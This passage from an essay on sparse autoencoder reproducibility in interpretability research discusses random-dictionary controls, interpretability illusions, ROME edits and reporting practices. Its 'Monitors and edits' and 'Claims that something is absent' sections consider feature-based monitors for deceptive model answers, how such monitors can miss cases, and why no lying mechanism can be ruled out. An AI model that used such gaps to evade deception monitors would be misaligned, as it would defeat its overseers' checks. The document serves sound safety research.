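The artificial test by Wang and colleagues shows that SAEs can agree with each other without being right. Their ordinary SAEs were more similar to each other (0.572) than to the true dictionary (0.479). If two learned directions each have a similarity of $c$ to the same true direction, and their errors are unrelated, their similarity to each other is about $c^2$. The Ordered SAEs had a similarity of 0.814 to the true dictionary, which predicts an agreement of $0.814^2$, or 0.66, almost exactly the measured 0.664. For the ordinary SAEs, the same calculation predicts only 0.23, far below the measured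 0.572. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that the ordinary SAEs made many of the same mistakes with every seed.

A constraint meant to make runs agree can cause them to share a mistake. For example, two true features might have directions 40 degrees apart, with each active alone on half the inputs at a strength of 1. If an Ordered SAE learns both correctly, its first feature alone misses half the inputs, giving an average squared error of 0.5, while the two features together have no error. Weighting these two errors equally gives a loss of 0.25. If the first feature instead points halfway between the true ones, it is 20 degrees from every activation. The error is then $\sin^2 20°$, or 0.12, both for the first feature alone and for the two together, so the incorrect solution has a lower loss than the correct one.

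Every seed could therefore learn the same blend. Wang and colleagues present a theorem that the best Ordered SAE recovers the true features, but this example meets the theorem's conditions and contradicts its conclusion. The proof assumes that whatever minimises the ordered loss also minimises the ordinary reconstruction error, but the blend minimises only the ordered loss.

The same problem can arise without an added constraint, as in the earlier example of a composite feature for letters in base64 text.

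### Random dictionaries and random networks

The simplest way to make a dictionary reproducible is to generate random directions once and give everyone the same list. Everyone's dictionary would then be identical, but nothing in it would come from the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a dictionary would fail the usual tests of SAE quality, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one control, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest of the SAE. In a weaker control, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

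On Gemma, the fully random directions explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a trained SAE of the same type. But the best single feature in each dictionary detected concepts such as sentiment or the language of a text with the same accuracy, 0.70. A dictionary with 73,728 features is so large that some will match a concept by chance.

The SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting points came much closer, explaining 79 per cent of the variance. Its features were about as easy to describe automatically as those of a trained SAE (0.88 compared with 0.90). It also matched or beat the trained SAE on a causal test that changes one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others alone. These tests therefore can't show that an SAE has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues stress that they are criticising the tests, not the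 whole idea of SAEs.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, a language model describes what activates it, then uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on marked tokens in new text.

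In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to near chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Features from random networks probably score well because these networks still give different words different activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for one word. Such a feature is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

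The trained models' features did differ in kind from the random models' features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Earlier results they cite also show differences between trained and random networks. Scores separated the two in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and SAEs found more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

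An SAE trained on a random network isn't necessarily wrong, because that network may represent its input word by word. But a feature isn't evidence of learned computation just because it is easy to describe. Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a randomised GPT-2 showed that retraining with other seeds is a useful extra check. However, a random network that represents words distinctly could still have some reproducible features, so the check doesn't settle whether a particular stable feature reflects something the network learned.

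### Testing dictionaries against known answers

Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know the features in advance. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and configured the SAEs with these numbers. When the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

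When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. This supports trusting common features more, and they also tend to recur across seeds. However, the features in this test occurred independently, whereas features in language often occur together.

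Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on a real image model with known inputs, using images that each contained four objects from a set of nine to 20. They gave the SAE exactly one feature per object, then measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. Archetypal SAEs scored about 0.94 on DINOv2, compared with 0.81 for TopK. The gain is bigger than it looks because, with 20 objects, each object is missing from 80 per cent of images, so a feature that is never active would be right that often.

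They also looked for directions the network is known to use, those its final layer reads to identify each class of image. With the largest dictionaries on the image model ConvNeXt, the best match to each class direction had an average similarity of 0.17 for TopK SAEs and 0.56 for an archetypal version. Matching these directions is better evidence than agreement between seeds, but it covers only the last step of the computation.

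For most features in a language model, no one knows the right answer, so the remaining test is whether the features predict the effects of intervening on the network. The predictions have to cover new situations. In a linear network, ablation results agree with the scores from any dictionary, so a single success is little evidence for one dictionary over another.

Suppose instead that a network takes two numbers and computes

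$$\max(x_1 - 1, 0) + \max(x_2 - 1, 0).$$

One dictionary has a feature for each number, and another has the same two directions turned by 45 degrees. With the first dictionary, removing the first number when it is 3 lowers the output by 2, whatever the second number is. With the turned dictionary, the effect of removing a feature can depend on the rest of the input. The feature along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same activation on the inputs (3, 1) and (2, 0). Removing it from (3, 1) gives (2, 2) and leaves the output at 2, but removing it from (2, 0) gives (1, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0.

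A researcher who measured each effect once and expected it to hold elsewhere would be right with the first dictionary but wrong with the second. If the network just added the two numbers, the researcher's predictions would be correct with either dictionary, so this test could not be used to choose between them.

Researchers should also compare such predictions with those from a random dictionary. In their causal test, Korznikov and colleagues trained a selection of features to produce the desired edit, and a good result may come partly from having so many directions to select from. A stricter test would fix the features and the expected effects before the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues found that predicted influence in attribution graphs matched measured influence, which would be stronger evidence if a transcoder with random directions did much worse. Korznikov and colleagues say that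 their controls would work for transcoders but have not tested this.

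## Does it matter if several explanations are equally good?

Researchers have no test yet that identifies one dictionary as the right one for a language model, and they disagree about how much that matters. Some see it as a defect to fix, some think a dictionary only has to be useful, and some philosophers of science expect one phenomenon to have several good explanations. How much it matters depends largely on what the explanation is for.

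### True features or useful ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a realist view, in which a network implements a particular algorithm. On that view, if two dictionaries give conflicting accounts of the algorithm, at least one account is wrong. Song and colleagues argue that training runs would have to agree before anyone could claim to have found a network's true features, and they don't make that claim themselves. They also argue that a circuit is suspect if its features change from run to run.

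Consistency would also save work, because a laboratory that retrains its SAE could keep most of its old feature descriptions if most features recur. Song and colleagues matched the features of two SAEs, generated a description of each feature automatically, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, while the least similar pairs averaged 1.71.

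Song and colleagues go further and suggest using agreement between runs as a stand-in for agreement with the true features, because agreement between runs was a practical lower bound in their artificial tests. That bound doesn't always hold. In Wang and colleagues' artificial test, the ordinary SAEs matched each other better than they matched the true features.

Srinivas proposes changing the network rather than the dictionary. Training optimizes only a network's outputs and leaves its internals largely free, so Srinivas would add constraints during training to make the internals less arbitrary. Forcing a network to be smooth makes its gradients less arbitrary, but it is an open question which constraints would do the same for features.

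Paulo and Belrose take the pragmatic view that finding features means looking for useful ways to divide up the activation space, and that one can always divide the resulting categories further. A good argument for this view is that a true list of features may not exist. Some research suggests that networks have features that don't lie along single directions, and Paulo and Belrose point out that different SAEs might then approximate the same feature in different ways. For example, if a network represented the hours of the day around a circle, one SAE might learn directions for 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock and another might learn directions halfway between those, and neither set would be truer than the other.

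Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if it is stable. This is clearly right for sharing descriptions between laboratories, but an unstable dictionary may still be useful for other purposes.

### When explanations conflict

Pluralists reject the search for a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a 2025 paper, criticises the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" and argues that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic. One explanation of indirect object identification might give the algorithm, which is to find the repeated name and output the other one. Another might identify which heads detect the repetition and which copy the other name. Both can be true, and they answer different questions.

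This defence fails when two explanations answer the same question in incompatible ways. In an example from Mahale, 41 per cent of the analysis settings that produced a circuit led to the conclusion that the early layers were responsible and the work was widely distributed. Another 28 per cent led to the conclusion that the late layers were responsible and only a few components did the work.

Mahale meant these statements to fit the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document their "general logic". Two auditors using the same tool on the same model could therefore file contradictory accounts. Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if one statement accounts for at least 80 per cent of the defensible settings under the most lenient rule. The most common statement had half that share. Even when Mahale left circuit size out of the statements and compared only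 circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs differed on the layers.

A pluralist could reply that each ablation method is a different experiment, so results from different settings answer different questions. This has some merit, but a reader who sees only "the early layers are responsible" can't tell which question it answers.

Some conflicts between explanations disappear when researchers claim less. If two researchers each claim only that their circuit can do a task alone, both can be right. Their claims conflict only if each says that their circuit is *the* mechanism the model uses.

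Other conflicts may be impossible to settle. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't always help. Suppose a network has two identical neurons, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. The circuit that uses neuron 1 is as simple as the one that uses neuron 2, and swapping the neurons turns one circuit into the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that no preference that respects such a symmetry can choose between the explanations. A realist can still respond by describing the two neurons as interchangeable copies instead of choosing one.

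### The dispute over interpretability illusions

It can be hard to tell whether an explanation describes what a network does or only what a researcher can make it do. Patching a single direction can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction, as the case that Lamsiyah and colleagues recount showed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

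Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, using the value from an input of 5. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. Patching the third unit also gives 5, so the researcher can't tell from the output which direction the network normally uses.

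Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one MLP block to carry the order of the two names in the indirect object task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent on average. The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent when they left out the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Patching all of the block's hidden activations didn't reduce the preference at all.

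Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights multiply to zero leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

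This objection depends on the vector's length, which is only about 0.45. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length makes the output 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test too, because removing its ignored part and rescaling it gives the same vector. The toy network has only one output, so this version of the test can't distinguish the two directions. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block writes to 768 dimensions.

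Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that an effect can be important without changing the answer, because several components usually contribute to the same signal.

Makelov and colleagues concede that a "true" explanation is hard to define. The MLP block might play no part in the task, or it might contain two directions that carry the name order and cancel each other out. Both explanations fit the result of patching the whole block. They prefer the first, partly because they found similar directions even after replacing the block's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that the directions don't reflect something the block learned for the task.

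Méloux and colleagues think that stating the goal of an explanation resolves the dispute, because a direction that lets researchers predict and control the model is useful even if the normal computation bypasses it. That settles whether the direction is useful, but not Wu and colleagues' further claim that such directions would be evidence of causal structure in the network.

### Monitors and edits

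A monitor needs a feature that predicts well, for instance one that is active when a model's answer is deceptive. If two dictionaries have different features that predict equally well, either will do, and using both may be better. Suppose each feature misses 10 per cent of deceptive answers and their misses are unrelated. A monitor that raises an alarm when either is active would miss only 1 per cent, though it would also raise more false alarms. A feature can work in a monitor even if the network doesn't use it, as Korznikov and colleagues showed with random dictionaries.

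Having several equally good features could still cause trouble on unfamiliar inputs, where two features with the same test accuracy may behave differently. The feature for words starting with S that was inactive on "short" shows that a feature can score well on average and still miss particular words. However, there seems to be no documented case of a deployed monitor failing because its designers chose one of several equally good features.

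An edit has to produce the intended change without side effects. A method called ROME (Meng and others, 2022) edits a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by changing the output weights $W$ of one MLP block to

$$W' = W + ab^{\top},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are vectors chosen for that fact. As Makelov and colleagues recount, Hase and others (2023) found that such edits can work even in blocks that don't seem to store the fact.

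For each edit, Makelov and colleagues constructed an intervention along a single direction that had nearly the same effect as the edit in many layers. When they removed the part of the direction that the original output weights ignore, the intervention produced less than 0.1 per cent of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. The edit can therefore work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

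If the goal is only to change a model's answer, it doesn't matter that edits in several places would work. But a successful edit to a block doesn't show that the block stored the fact. Side effects also need separate tests, because studies that Makelov and colleagues cite found that edited models often fail to update logically related facts. Two edits that produce the same new answer can differ in whether they update those related facts.

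### Claims that something is absent

Having several equally good explanations is most harmful when researchers want to show that a model lacks a mechanism. One good explanation is enough to show that a model can do something in a certain way, but researchers have to rule out every alternative to show that it has no way of doing it. Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features, which might let researchers verify that "a model will never lie".

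Many interpretable features appear with only some random seeds, so a researcher who searches a single dictionary for a feature related to lying could miss one that would have appeared with another seed.

Using more SAEs reduces the chance that all of them miss a given feature, but perhaps not by enough. If each SAE has an independent 30 per cent chance of learning the feature, the chance that nine SAEs all miss it is $0.7^9$, or about 4 per cent. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, the chance that all nine miss it is about 63 per cent. The relevant information may also be in the error term of every SAE.

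Even a complete list of features would not be enough, because a model might lie by combining ordinary features that individually have nothing to do with lying. Removing one known mechanism also doesn't prove that no others exist, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small showed. A dictionary that misses the mechanism isn't useful for this purpose, which is the pragmatist's test, and a pluralist can't dismiss the omission as a different perspective.

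### What researchers should report

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. For a feature attribution, that means stating the dictionary, prompts, baseline, scoring method and thresholds, and showing how the conclusion changes when these vary.

Checking the circuit's structure is not enough. In Mahale's experiment, the combination of ablation and corruption explained 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size, while the evaluation metric explained less than 1 per cent. Yet the metric had the largest effect on the final statement. Someone who looked only at circuit size would have standardised the ablation and corruption instead of the metric.

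Parekh suggests sorting a circuit's edges into core, contingent and noise according to how often they appear across settings. The result depends on which settings the researcher includes, so the researcher should list them too. In their study of circuit variance, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts. As a preliminary guideline, they call a circuit stable if the average overlap between the circuits found is above 0.8. Their own circuits averaged well below that. A feature circuit could pass this test and still depend on the SAE's random seed, because resampling the prompts doesn't change the dictionary.

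Song and colleagues want every SAE study to report a consistency score, ideally broken down by how often features are active. The breakdown would show whether a high average comes mainly from frequently active features. A particular circuit may still rely on features that don't recur in SAEs trained from different seeds. It would be more informative to repeat the attribution with several of these SAEs and report how often each feature recurs with a similar attribution score.

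If the individual features change but still span the same subspace, the claim should be about the subspace. In the earlier example with the activation (3, 1), only the total effect of the plane was the same for both dictionaries. A claim about the subspace is less informative because it doesn't divide the effect between concepts a person could name. Song and colleagues list agreement between subspaces as one of the broader kinds of consistency that still need suitable measures.

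Researchers who claim that a model lacks a feature should state how many dictionaries they searched, whether those dictionaries were trained with different seeds, and how much of the behaviour depended on the error terms. "We found no such feature in nine dictionaries" is a much weaker claim than "the model has no such feature", but another researcher can test it by training a tenth dictionary and searching that too.
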